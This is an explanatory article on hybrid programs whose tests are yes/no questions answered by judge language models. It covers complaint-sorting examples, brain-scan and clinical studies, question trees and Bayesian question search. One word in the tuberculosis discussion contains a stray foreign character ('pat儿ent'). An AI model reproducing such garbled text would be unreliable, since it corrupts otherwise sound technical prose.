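# Hybrid programs whose predicates are natural-language concepts evaluated by language models

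## What is a program with predicates written in words?

A *hybrid program* is a decision procedure with an explicit structure in which at least one test is a question in ordinary language. The procedure can be, for example, a decision tree, a weighted sum, a database query or ordinary code. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, answers the question, and the program uses the answer as a truth value. Anyone who reads code can follow the program's structure, but nobody can follow the network's computation in the same way.

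Suppose a company sorts its customers' complaints like this:

```
if holds("the text reports a physical injury", complaint)
   and not holds("the injury is hypothetical", complaint):
    escalate
else if amount_claimed > 500:
    review
else:
    close
```

The function `holds` sends a phrase and the complaint to a language model and returns true or false, so two of the three tests are written in words. The comparison with 500 is code, and so are the words "and", "not", "if" and "else" that join the tests. One customer writes that a kettle's handle came off and burned her hand, and she wants her 40 dollars back. The model should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the complaint escalates. Another customer claims 900 dollars and writes that the same handle "could have scalded my son". The model might answer the first question either way. A no rules out escalation immediately,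 and after a yes, the second question rules it out if the model correctly identifies the injury as hypothetical. The complaint then goes to review because 900 exceeds 500.

### The verbal predicate

In logic, a predicate is a statement with a gap, such as "x exceeds 500", that becomes true or false once something fills the gap. A *verbal predicate* is a statement or question of this kind in ordinary language. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a predicate φ as a string of words whose denotation ⟦φ⟧ is a function that maps every text to 0 or 1. The paper's example, "discusses the U.S. Election", has the value 1 on the text "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?", although the two share no words.

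On paper the denotation depends on the phrase and the text and nothing else. To compute it, however, Zhong and colleagues prompt a language model, and then three more things enter. In full, a verbal predicate is

*v* = *J*(*q*, *x*, *M*, *p*, *d*)

where *q* is the question, *x* the input, *M* the model, *p* the prompt that wraps the question and the input, and *d* the decoding settings, which turn the model's probabilities into an actual word of output. The value *v* is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

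A model in the role of *M* is a *judge model*. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a judge as a model that receives one or two texts and an instruction, and returns a label from a small fixed set. Evaluating a verbal predicate is the simplest case, with two labels. Most research on judges concerns models that grade other models' output. Judges sometimes fail to return a label. On one task in *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of the calls and returned unusable text on another 22%. The complaint sorter still needs a line to handle such failures.

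A change to the question *q* is an ordinary edit, visible in the source, but it can be subtle. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) points out that a concept as simple as smoking status has endless closely related concepts, such as whether the patient has quit or whether the patient uses any substance at all. Changes to the other settings can also alter the program, even though the question stays the same.

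A predicate's result can change with the wording of its prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked language-model judges whether a statement was "factually correct" and, in another wording, whether it was "accurate". Across 250 statements and several such rewordings, the small model Llama 3 8B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, and 88.4% of the time when the wording changed. Across all the judges whose answers were steady enough to compare, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points on this task. Few programmers would expect that edit to matter, though the two wordings might not mean quite the same thing and no one has independently checked the pairs.

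Replacing the model matters more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) kept the prompt fixed and replaced each model that scored research proposals with the next release in its family. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 37% changed for the Qwen models, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this is sampling noise, but the new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, which makes it a different judge from the one it replaced.

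Using the same model name does not guarantee using the same model. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains that a service that resells access to models may send requests for one name to several providers, which run the model at different numerical precision. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) adds that vendors can point a name at a new model, and reports that a vendor withdrew one of the study's judges partway through.

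The most important decoding setting is *temperature*. At temperature 1, the software draws each output word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 answers yes on about seven runs in ten. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable word, but answers often still vary between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum. When a server processes several users' requests together, that order changes with the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies this as the largest source of the variation, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a similar account.

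The resulting shifts matter mainly in doubtful cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found them negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The answer for the burned hand should therefore be the same every day, while the answer for the kettle that could have scalded someone may change. Engineers can remove this variation with a serving mode that LMSYS describes. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests running an open model locally under controlled conditions, or storing each answer and reusing it.

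### Trees, sums and bottlenecks

The complaint sorter is a *decision tree*. It runs one test at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to an outcome. In *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) build such trees in a language with only three constructions: the input, a branch, and a call to a model with an instruction.

A *linear model* runs all its tests, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. Zhong and colleagues give the weight −5 to "is in English" and 3 to "is sports-related". An English recipe then scores −5, an English match report −2 and a Spanish match report 3. *Logistic regression* adds a constant to such a sum and passes the total *z* through 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which yields a probability between 0 and 1. The first condition of the complaint sorter can also be written as a linear model that subtracts the second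 answer from the first and escalates if the result exceeds one half. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) builds both branching and scoring programs for clinical rules from one set of elementary tests.

A *concept bottleneck model* scores an input on named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. In the version of Feng and colleagues, a concept is a question such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" A language model answers with 1 or 0, and logistic regression makes the prediction from the answers. They present the design as a compromise between a model that people can read and one that they can't. The design works as intended only if the scores carry no information beyond the named concepts. Researchers use the term *leakage* for cases where the scores do carry extra information.

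Ordinary code gives the most freedom to mix computed conditions with ones a model judges. In Liang, Kumar and colleagues' *VisualPredicator* (2024), a simulated robot must determine whether it is holding a block. A short Python function first reads the position of the gripper's fingers and returns false if the hand is open. Otherwise, it crops the camera image and asks a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, whether the statement "the robot is holding the block" is true. The function therefore calls the model only for cases that have no known formula.

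### Two extremes

The company could also drop the program and give a model the whole rule in prose: escalate complaints about real injuries, review claims over 500, close the rest. That takes a minute to write and handles situations nobody foresaw, but it gives up most of the control. Mazza and Levi (2026) compile written policies into programs of narrow questions in *SCOPE*. They object that a single model applying a long policy is expensive and changes its verdicts from run to run. When they ran one task five times, matching a user's message to the tiles on a financial dashboard, GPT-5.5 changed its prediction at least once on 37% of the examples and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Two cheaper models that executed a compiled program did so on 5–7%.

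The comparison mixes two causes, because the large models reasoned at length before answering and the cheap ones did not. Splitting a rule also does not always improve accuracy. DeepSeek's model with the compiled programs scored higher than GPT-5.5 with the whole policy on two of the study's four tasks and lower on the other two, once by a wide margin (0.78 against 0.94).

A prose rule can also fail without anyone noticing. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 directly which home-equity borrowers were at risk of default. The model put 77–85% of them in the risky class and was right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance. When it instead answered ten yes/no questions about each borrower and logistic regression combined the answers, accuracy rose to 69.0%. Asking directly worked better for sorting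 news by topic (89.7% against 81.3%), presumably because a label like "Sports" needs no explanation. Each dataset had only 500 examples, and some of the credit questions were numerical thresholds that code could have tested without a model.

At the opposite extreme, no model takes part in the decision. A list of forbidden words takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result for the same text, but, as Mazza and Levi note, it misses anything its patterns do not literally contain. A search for "burn" and "injury" misses "my hand blistered" and catches "this has burned through my savings". Equations and trees over numbers have a related weakness. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) observe that a decision tree is only as good as the features it receives, so they have a language model write new features as code. *Coding LLMs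 Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) has a coding model write the complete set of rules, which then runs without a model. This method beats similar rule learners on text by large margins, so pure code can do better than a word list suggests. However, a person or a model still has to specify in advance which patterns of text indicate an injury.

### Why people want them

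Much of the demand comes from people who are accountable for decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain adverse decisions, and Butler and colleagues argue that regulators already accept the weights of a linear model as an explanation. Mazza and Levi's programs record every question, the exact text it applied to and the answer, so a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can find the step that produced it. The structure also permits precise edits. If the company raises its limit from 500 to 600, the only complaints affected are those that do not escalate and claim more than 500 but no more than 600, which move from review to closed. The same edit to a prose rule might change the outcome of any complaint.

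Scientists can also use verbal predicates to turn a loose hypothesis into one that makes numerical predictions. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, using brain scans of three people who listened to more than 20 hours of stories. The hypothesis "This region responds to places" became the question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?", with a weight for each small region of the brain. A linear model with 29 such questions predicted the scans slightly better than an established readable model with 985 features (a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118). The 29 questions and their weights are the entire hypothesis, which another laboratory can test if it also knows which judge model answered the questions.

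Others want to replace an opaque predictor entirely. Wang and colleagues require that a person with no knowledge of the field be able to apply the learned rules by hand. They tested this on creatures from a video game released after most models' training data ended. Feng and colleagues worked with a hospital's data science team that was revising an existing prediction model, and the clinicians there found the version written in words much easier to understand and act on.

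### What makes code verifiable

Five properties let people check ordinary code, and the test `amount_claimed > 500` has all of them.

The primitives of an ordinary program have fixed meanings. The test "greater than 500" is false of 500 and true of 501 on every machine and in every year. Computer scientists worked to secure this consistency. In *Retrospective*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare (2009) recalls looking for axioms like Euclid's, strong enough for programmers to rely on and weak enough that very different hardware could satisfy them.

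The comparison gives the same answer every time for the same claim, so the company can run it again if a customer disputes a decision about a claim of 640.

A programmer can test the predicate "more than 500" by trying 499, 500 and 501, because the boundary and the right answers on both sides are known. These tests will catch the most likely mistake, which is writing "at least" for "more than". "Reports a physical injury" also has a boundary, somewhere between a burned hand and a hand that felt warm, but no test cases can sit exactly on either side of it, and two careful people may disagree about the right answers.

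A reader can work out how such a program behaves from its parts, without running it. The complaint sorter's three yes/no tests have eight possible combinations of answers, of which two lead to escalation, three to review and three to closure.

Finally, proofs can cover all inputs, including untested ones. The company can prove that the program never closes a complaint claiming more than 500, because such a complaint either meets the first condition and escalates, or fails it and goes to review. The proof holds even if the judge model answers badly, as long as it answers. Proofs have a limit even in pure code. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), on generating C programs together with formal contracts, notes that a proof shows that the code meets its contract, but not that the contract captures the requirement expressed in words. In the complaint sorter, that gap lies inside the program.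 No proof from the program's text can establish that every customer with a real injury gets escalated, because that depends on what the judge model counts as an injury.

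## How are linear and tree models built over yes/no questions?

A person chose all three tests in the complaint sorter. A larger program might need dozens of questions. A language model can write those questions as well as answer them, and standard statistical methods can then fit weights or choose branches to match thousands of labelled examples.

### A weighted sum of answers

The brain study by Benara and colleagues shows the whole procedure for a linear model. Their method, QA-Emb, turns a text into an *embedding*, a row of numbers, where each number is the answer to one question. In most embeddings, a person could not say what the individual numbers mean.

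GPT-4 wrote the 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence include dialogue?", in response to six prompts. Several prompts asked for questions about first-person stories, one asked for properties that might matter based on neuroscience, and one included sentences from the stories.

Two small open models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered every question about every run of ten words in the stories. Each model gave over 100 million answers for the training stories, which contain about 154,000 such runs. The researchers averaged the two models' answers, so a question got a fractional value when the models disagreed.

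An *elastic net* then shortened the list. This is a linear regression with two penalties. One grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which removes those questions. The other grows with the square of the weights and keeps them small. Finally, *ridge regression*, which has only the squared penalty, fitted the weights of the remaining questions. In the usual squared form, the objective is

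```
min over Q [ min over θ  Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − θᵀ v_Q(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖θ‖² ]
```

where *Q* is the set of questions, *v_Q*(*xᵢ*) the row of answers for text *xᵢ*, *Yᵢ* the measured brain response, θ the weights and λ the strength of the penalty. The inner minimum is easy to compute. The outer one ranges over every possible set of yes/no questions, which no algorithm can search completely, so GPT-4's list and the elastic net serve as a substitute.

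In this small example with invented weights, the model predicts how strongly one brain region responds to the words "so I walked into her tiny kitchen and nobody was".

| Question | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it describe a physical setting? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does it describe a physical action? | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Does it include dialogue? | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is 0.7. If the judge wrongly finds dialogue in the text, the third contribution becomes −0.3 and the prediction drops to 0.4. If it instead fails to detect the kitchen, the prediction drops to 0.2. Each flipped answer changes the sum by that question's weight, whatever the other answers are. Blood flow lags behind the words by a few seconds, so the real model includes time-shifted copies of every answer and therefore has several weights per question for each region.

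The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 across the three subjects with the scans for two stories that the researchers had held back. This was 26% better than Eng1000, the established readable model, which describes each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 other words. It was also 5% better than a model based on the activations of BERT, a language network from 2018, but 7% worse than the best model based on LLaMA's activations. The correlation is low partly because it is averaged over about 100,000 small regions, many of which have little to do with language.

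The 29-question version, which narrowly beat Eng1000, comes from only one of the three subjects, whose scans were the easiest to predict. Its list also shows how hard weights can be to interpret. The two questions with the lowest average weights are "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?", which mean the same thing. The squared penalty favors such duplicates, because two weights of *w*/2 incur half the penalty of one weight of *w*. If the two weights mostly have the same sign, a single question about places would have ranked first. Anyone who judges importance by the weights should therefore check for near-duplicates first.

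### Replacing the judge with a small network

A new story would need 674 more answers for each run of ten words. To reduce the computation, Benara and colleagues trained one small network, RoBERTa, to reproduce all of LLaMA-3 8B's answers in one pass per text, with one output for each question. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called *distillation*.

On the two held-out stories, the small network matched the judge's answers 88.5% of the time. The predictions' average correlation with the scans fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.111, or to 0.113 when the network gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers. The errors had little effect because each prediction combines many questions and several runs of words.

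The 88.5% is hard to interpret because most of the 674 questions are presumably false of any given ten words, so a network that always answered no might also match the judge quite often. The figure also measures agreement with LLaMA-3 8B, which itself makes mistakes. The judges did well on average on 54 datasets of yes/no questions but close to chance on some. A program that depends on a single answer also can't average out errors. In the complaint sorter, a judge with this error rate would get the injury question wrong for about one complaint in nine.

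### Are 35 questions as good as a language model's internals?

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, started with 606 questions and kept 35. They tested the resulting model on the original three subjects and five new ones. It beat Eng1000 by 13.9% and, unlike the 2024 model, also beat models based on LLaMA's activations, by 12.0% on average. With only five stories of training data, it beat the best alternative by 43.4%.

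A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts most of the work but doubts that the questions outperform LLaMA. LLaMA clearly predicted one of the original three subjects better than the questions did. In another subject, the questions lost their advantage when the comparison covered all regions instead of 100 summary components. The percentages also make small differences look large. The reviewer estimates that the 43.4% corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.015 to 0.025. The reviewer would accept that the 35 questions perform about as well as LLaMA and are easier to interpret.

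Later evidence fits that more modest claim. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open models rate each word in its context from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as colour and pleasantness. These ratings predicted brain scans about as well as the 35 questions did across the whole brain, and better in the angular gyrus, a region that helps process meaning. The activations of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, predicted the scans better than the ratings did. These results don't show whether graded answers are better than yes/no answers in general, because the ratings and the questions also cover different things.

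The reviewer's deeper objection is that good predictions alone can't show that the brain is organised around "journeys" or "places", which are simply the features that people find convenient. If someone rotates the space in which the 35 answers lie, replacing them with 35 mixtures of those answers, ridge regression makes exactly the same predictions with completely different weights.

Singh and colleagues tested the weights by writing new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, though they rescanned only one of the subjects. For 33 of the 35 questions, the pattern of weights correlated positively with the new responses. The average correlation was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the 1% of regions that the model predicted best. This test relies on named questions, because an experimenter can write a paragraph about places but would struggle to write one about an arbitrary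 mixture of 35 properties.

### Clinical notes and soft answers

The same design appeared earlier in medicine. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) had a radiologist write questions about chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?" They answered the questions using Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital wouldn't have to send its records to an outside company. Logistic regression then predicted the diagnosis from the answers. For three other tasks, including predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, the questions covered ten common diagnoses, and some versions added two broader ones.

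McInerney and colleagues compared hard answers with soft ones. A hard answer is 1 if "yes" is the model's most likely next word and 0 otherwise. A soft answer is

*f* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

so a confident yes might count as 0.95 and a doubtful one as 0.55. Hard answers did worse on every task. The study measured this by the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, which fell by between 0.02 and 0.09. A soft answer keeps the judge's uncertainty, though it might also allow leakage.

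Even with soft answers, the method predicted less well than a fine-tuned BERT or a linear model over counts of 30,000 words. The X-ray comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because an automatic tool produced the labels from the wording of the reports, which word counts can capture directly. Asking Flan-T5 to predict the outcome itself worked worse than the linear model on two tasks, equally well on one and slightly better on another.

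Judge errors can also distort the weights. In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis received one of the largest weights when Flan-T5 inferred the diagnoses, but not when the researchers used the diagnosis codes in the patients' records. They suspect that the judge's mistakes caused the difference. The large weight is medically plausible, so a doctor couldn't tell from the weights alone that the recorded codes don't support it.

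Accuracy can still drop when newer language models answer the questions. *ClinStructor* (2025) used Qwen 32B and LLaMA 70B to structure clinical notes as answers to questions, and found that the extra control over the features often lowered performance.

Other tasks suit the design better. The ten-question models of Butler and colleagues averaged 63.8% over their three tasks, against 57.9% for logistic regression over word counts and 59.7% for asking Claude Haiku 4.5 directly. Most of the lead over direct questioning comes from the credit data. On a task with seven emotions, the ten-question model scored 41.0% and direct questioning 38.7%, a small difference for test sets of 100 examples. This version also needs few model calls, because the language model answers all ten questions in a single prompt.

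The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fitted a sparse logistic regression to predict which of two replies to an online post had changed the poster's mind. Features that a language model proposed without seeing any data gave some of the most accurate predictions when the regression used only a few features, but adding more of them soon stopped improving accuracy.

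### Growing a tree of questions

An early method for combining verbal predicates with a decision tree used the large model only during development. Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023) designed it, in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, to detect incoherent answers that fourth-grade pupils gave to mathematics questions. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT proposed five yes/no questions for each of 21 examples, and the researchers grouped these by hand into ten. ChatGPT then answered the ten questions for a tenth of the training data, and the researchers used its answers to train a small BERT model to answer any yes/no question about any text. A standard algorithm built the decision tree from BERT's answers.

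The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases that the model finds. The tree scored 55.6 with the yes/no answers alone, 73.8 with hand-written language rules and 78.1 with both. A BERT model that classified the pupils' answers directly scored 67.1, and the best ChatGPT prompt scored 62.2. In a second task, sorting scientific abstracts, the yes/no answers alone scored slightly lower than word sequences (62.3 against 65.2).

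In the Agentic Classification Tree of Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, a language model also writes the questions, one for each branching point, or *node*. The method follows the classic algorithm for decision trees, which chooses the test at each node that best separates the classes. It scores a group of examples by its *Gini impurity*,

Gini = 1 − Σ *pₖ*²

where *pₖ* is the share of class *k* in the group. A group with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. The score of a question is the average impurity of its yes group and its no group, weighted by their sizes.

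Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis. The answer to "Does the patient cough up blood?" is yes for 20 patients, all with tuberculosis. The other 80 include 30 with the disease, so their impurity is 1 − 0.375² − 0.625² ≈ 0.47, and the question scores 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ 0.375. The answer to "Is the patient very tired?" is yes for 50 patients, 35 of them with tuberculosis. Both of its groups have impurity 0.42, so it scores 0.42. Either question alone would classify 70 patients correctly, but the algorithm picks the first because its score is lower. The 20 patients who cough up blood need no further questions, so later questions only have to separate the other 80.

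Unlike an ordinary tree algorithm, which can try every word or threshold in its data, Grari and colleagues' method can't try every possible question. It therefore starts with a generic one that asks whether the example belongs "to the positive class". After the judge has sorted the training examples, a language model receives samples of those sorted correctly and incorrectly, describes what distinguishes them and rewrites the question. This cycle repeats up to 20 times, and the version with the lowest impurity becomes the node's question. The method then repeats the process on each of the two resulting groups.

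In one run on tuberculosis, the empty question scored 0.495. The first rewrite covered "severe systemic symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever" and scored 0.470. The model's criticism was that fever and weight loss also occurred in the other patients, so the next version covered only coughing up blood and scored 0.468. The instructions forbid vague words such as "might" and allow at most two uses of "and" or "or", which keeps the questions readable.

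The score depends on the judge's answers, so the search favours wordings that work for that judge. A question about "severe" symptoms might separate the patients well only because of how one model interprets "severe". If the company that runs the tree changes its judge, it should measure the impurity of every node again.

Grari and colleagues tested the trees on five tasks, with 600 to 923 training examples each. The judges were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, all small models by 2025 standards. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the largest trees they tried. For the "tuned prompt", they asked the same four judges for the class directly, with up to eight worked examples. The word tree splits on word frequencies and uses no judge. RoBERTa is a network they trained on each task.

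| Task | Question tree, mean of four judges | Question tree, GPT-4.1 Mini | Tuned prompt, mean of four judges | Word tree | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergy | 72.8 | 82.3 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 93.4 | 98.8 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 99.6 |
| Bank customers who leave | 65.2 | 68.7 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
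| Film reviews | 95.1 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 66.8 | 92.7 |

The question tree beat the tuned prompt on four tasks and tied on the fifth, even though the prompt described the task and the tree had to discover it. RoBERTa, which is not interpretable, beat even the tree with GPT-4.1 Mini on three tasks. On the tuberculosis task, the word tree did better on average than the question tree, the least favorable result for natural-language predicates. The pat儿ent descriptions are computer-generated and repeat set phrases, which presumably favors word counts. With about 2,000 training examples instead of 600, the word tree reached 85.5% and a deeper question tree with GPT-4.1 Mini reached 81.4%.

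The word tree is harder to understand, though, because some of its nodes test for words like "our" and "any", which a doctor can neither agree nor disagree with.

A better judge helps the tree more than it helps a prompt. On the tuberculosis task, a depth-three tree scored 67.2% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 81.8% with the full GPT-4.1, while the tuned prompt stayed at about 68%. On bank customers, the tree with the full GPT-4.1 matched RoBERTa at 72.5%. Models have improved since then, so such trees would probably score higher now than the averages in the table.

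### Trees with code in them

Some tests can be evaluated without a language model. *GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) allows nodes that a language model answers, nodes computed by a short Python function that the model has written, and nodes that split the data by category. The experiments used only the nodes that a model answers, because the models of the time often wrote unreliable code and the data had few categories.

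The task was to predict which start-up founders would succeed, with success defined as a sale, flotation or funding round worth over $500 million. GPT-4o-mini first summarised what successful founders had in common, 250 profiles at a time. It then proposed up to three questions for each field of the profile, and the algorithm kept the question with the lowest Gini impurity. Training one tree on about 6,000 founders took 10 hours and cost about $30.

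The trees classified 87.6% of founders correctly. Always predicting failure would have been right 90.1% of the time, because only 978 of the 9,892 founders in the data succeeded, so precision is more informative than accuracy here. Of the founders the trees picked as likely to succeed, 37.3% had succeeded, compared with 15.7% of those GPT-4o picked when asked directly and 9.9% of all founders. After experts revised the trees by hand, precision rose to 40.8%, but the share of successful founders that the trees found fell from 27.1% to 23.4%.

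The trees do outperform GPT-4o, but this is not surprising, because they learned from thousands of labelled founders while GPT-4o was given none in one version and four in another. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that their trees beat leading venture capital firms, but that comparison is weaker. The firms chose from a different set of companies before anyone knew the outcomes, while GPT-4o-mini's training data may well mention the founders who later became famous.

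### What one wrong answer does

None of these studies fits both a weighted sum and a tree to the same answers, so the clearest way to compare them is to work out how one wrong answer affects each. In the kitchen example, a wrong answer moved the prediction by that question's weight. In a tree, a wrong answer at the first node sends the case down the wrong branch. If the judge overlooks that a patient coughs up blood, the remaining questions are ones the algorithm chose for patients who don't, and answering them correctly may not repair the mistake. The error is harmless only if the wrong branch happens to end in the same prediction as the right one.

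Suppose the judge gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A case that passes through three nodes of a tree then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of taking a wrong branch. A linear model might instead add up nine equally weighted answers and predict "yes" if at least five are yes. A case with seven true yeses then gets the wrong prediction only about 2% of the time, because several errors must coincide, but a case with just five true yeses gets the wrong prediction about 29% of the time. The sum is therefore more reliable than the tree on clear cases but about as error-prone on close ones. In practice one judge answers all the questions, so its errors are probably not independent, and the sum's advantage on clear cases is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

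A weighted sum also allows a simple guarantee for each decision. If the score is 0.6 above the threshold, wrong hard answers can reverse the decision only if the absolute values of their weights add up to at least 0.6. An auditor can check this from the weights and the score without calling the model again. To check a tree in the same way, the auditor would have to ask the questions on the branches the case never reached.

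A tree skips most of its questions for each case, so it needs fewer answers from the language model than a weighted sum, which needs all of them. In the trees of Grari and colleagues, a tuberculosis case passed through about three nodes on average, and a spam message through little more than one.

Trees can also express rules that a weighted sum can't. Suppose a clinic wants to flag records of patients who have a diabetes diagnosis but take no diabetes drug, or who take one without the diagnosis. A weighted sum would give the two answers weights *a* and *b* and flag any score above a threshold *t*. Each yes alone should raise a flag, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. A record with no yes scores 0 and shouldn't be flagged, so *t* can't be negative. Then *a* + *b* > *t*, and the sum wrongly flags every diagnosed patient who takes a diabetes drug. A two-level tree can express the rule by testing for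 the diagnosis first and then for the drug on each branch.

*IDEA* (2026) gives a weighted sum some of this ability by adding a weight for each pair of questions:

*z* = α + Σ β*ᵢ* *fᵢ* + Σ γ*ᵢⱼ* *fᵢ* *fⱼ*

In the clinic's case, weights of 1 for each answer and −2 for the pair solve the problem with a threshold of 0.5. The number of pairs grows from 3 for three questions to 406 for 29, so *IDEA* applies an elastic net to the pair weights alone to remove most of them. The pairs also make the sum less stable, because a wrong answer to question *i* now shifts the score by β*ᵢ* plus the weights of its pairs with every other question answered yes. If the judge wrongly reports a diabetes drug, the clinic's score rises by 1 for a patient without the diagnosis and falls by 1 for a patient with it.

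## How are useful questions found among endless candidates?

Given a list of questions, logistic regression finds the best weights in seconds. Finding the questions is much harder. A fitting algorithm can calculate how a slightly larger weight would change the error, but a question's wording can't be adjusted in small numerical steps. Changing "Does the patient smoke?" to "Has the patient ever smoked?" might alter the answer for a few patients or for hundreds, and the only way to find out is to ask the judge model about every patient. Each candidate therefore requires one answer per example. When Zhong and colleagues tried about 100 candidates on 1,024 texts, they needed roughly 100,000 calls to a language model.

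A fixed list of questions, such as the 674 in the brain study, avoids the search but may omit one that matters. If it does, the regression gives weight to whichever listed question correlates best with the missing one, and a reader may mistake that question for the real reason. Several methods therefore use the data to suggest questions.

### Learning from mistakes

The simplest method is to show a language model the cases that the current program gets wrong and ask it for a new question. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) call the resulting program a text bottleneck model in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Suppose such a model predicts the star ratings of restaurant reviews from two questions, one about the food and one about the atmosphere. A three-star review praises both but complains about the short menu, and a five-star review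 praises everything. Both reviews get the same answers, so no weighting of the answers can separate them. GPT-4 receives hard cases like these and proposes another question, perhaps about the variety of the menu.

GPT-4 then answers the new question for the training reviews. Each answer counts as +1 if the review is positive on that point, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is unclear or silent. The program refits its weights, then keeps the question if predictions on 100 randomly chosen training reviews improve by more than a set threshold. It starts with no questions and runs this cycle 30 times.

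On three sentiment classification tasks, the text bottleneck models averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4 given up to ten worked examples and 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on each task. On six other tasks, including news topics and patents, the text bottleneck models scored lowest, at 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4 and 82.3% for the trained GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into independent parts, while in fake news, for example, the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it. Most of the tasks had only 250 training and 250 test examples, because each text needs several GPT-4 queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) treats the need for so many queries as the method's main obstacle.

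The search is greedy, adding one question at a time and never removing any. Ludan and colleagues reviewed the accepted questions themselves and judged that 25% repeated an earlier one. The search also tests new questions on training data, which makes overfitting more likely. With 50 training reviews instead of 250, predictions improved until the program had about five questions, then got worse as it accepted very specific ones, such as a question about misleading menus.

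Other searches revise existing candidates. Grari and colleagues revise the questions in their trees. Butler and colleagues have a model write a complete list in one pass, then refine it over several rounds.

### Proposing on one half of the data and checking on the other

Feng and colleagues designed a method, BC-LLM, that can replace any question at any time and tests each replacement on data that the proposal did not use. The model is a logistic regression with a fixed number *K* of questions, usually between 4 and 10:

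P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(*x*) + … + θ*ₖ*φ*ₖ*(*x*))

Here φ₁(*x*) is the answer to the first question about input *x*, the θs are weights, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The method drops one of the *K* questions, asks a language model for a replacement and decides whether to accept it. Then it moves to the next question, and after the last one it starts again. The aim is to visit sets of questions in proportion to their *posterior probability*, which is how plausible each set is in light of the data. A standard algorithm, Metropolis-within-Gibbs, achieves this by replacing the old question *c* with the candidate *c′* with probability

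α = min{ 1, [*p*(*c′* | data) · *Q*(*c*)] / [*p*(*c* | data) · *Q*(*c′*)] }

where *p* is the posterior probability with the other questions held fixed and *Q* the probability that the language model proposes a given question. Dividing by *Q*(*c′*) stops the method from favouring a question merely because the language model proposes it often.

How well this works depends on what data the language model is given before it proposes questions. If it is given none, *Q* is its prior over which questions are useful. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the labels, so the prior cancels and α depends only on how well each question predicts the labels. The test is valid, but most questions proposed without data fail it, and each failure still requires one answer per example.

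If the language model is given all the data, its proposals are much better. However, *Q* is then assumed to be the posterior itself, so everything in the fraction cancels and α is always 1. The method therefore accepts every proposal, including the bad ones, and has no data left with which to reject them.

BC-LLM randomly splits the data at each step, usually into halves. The language model sees a summary of the half *S* before it proposes, and the other half, *S*ᶜ, decides. The part of the posterior that comes from *S* cancels against *Q*, which leaves

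α = min{ 1, *p*(*y* in *S*ᶜ | *y* in *S*, *c′*) / *p*(*y* in *S*ᶜ | *y* in *S*, *c*) }

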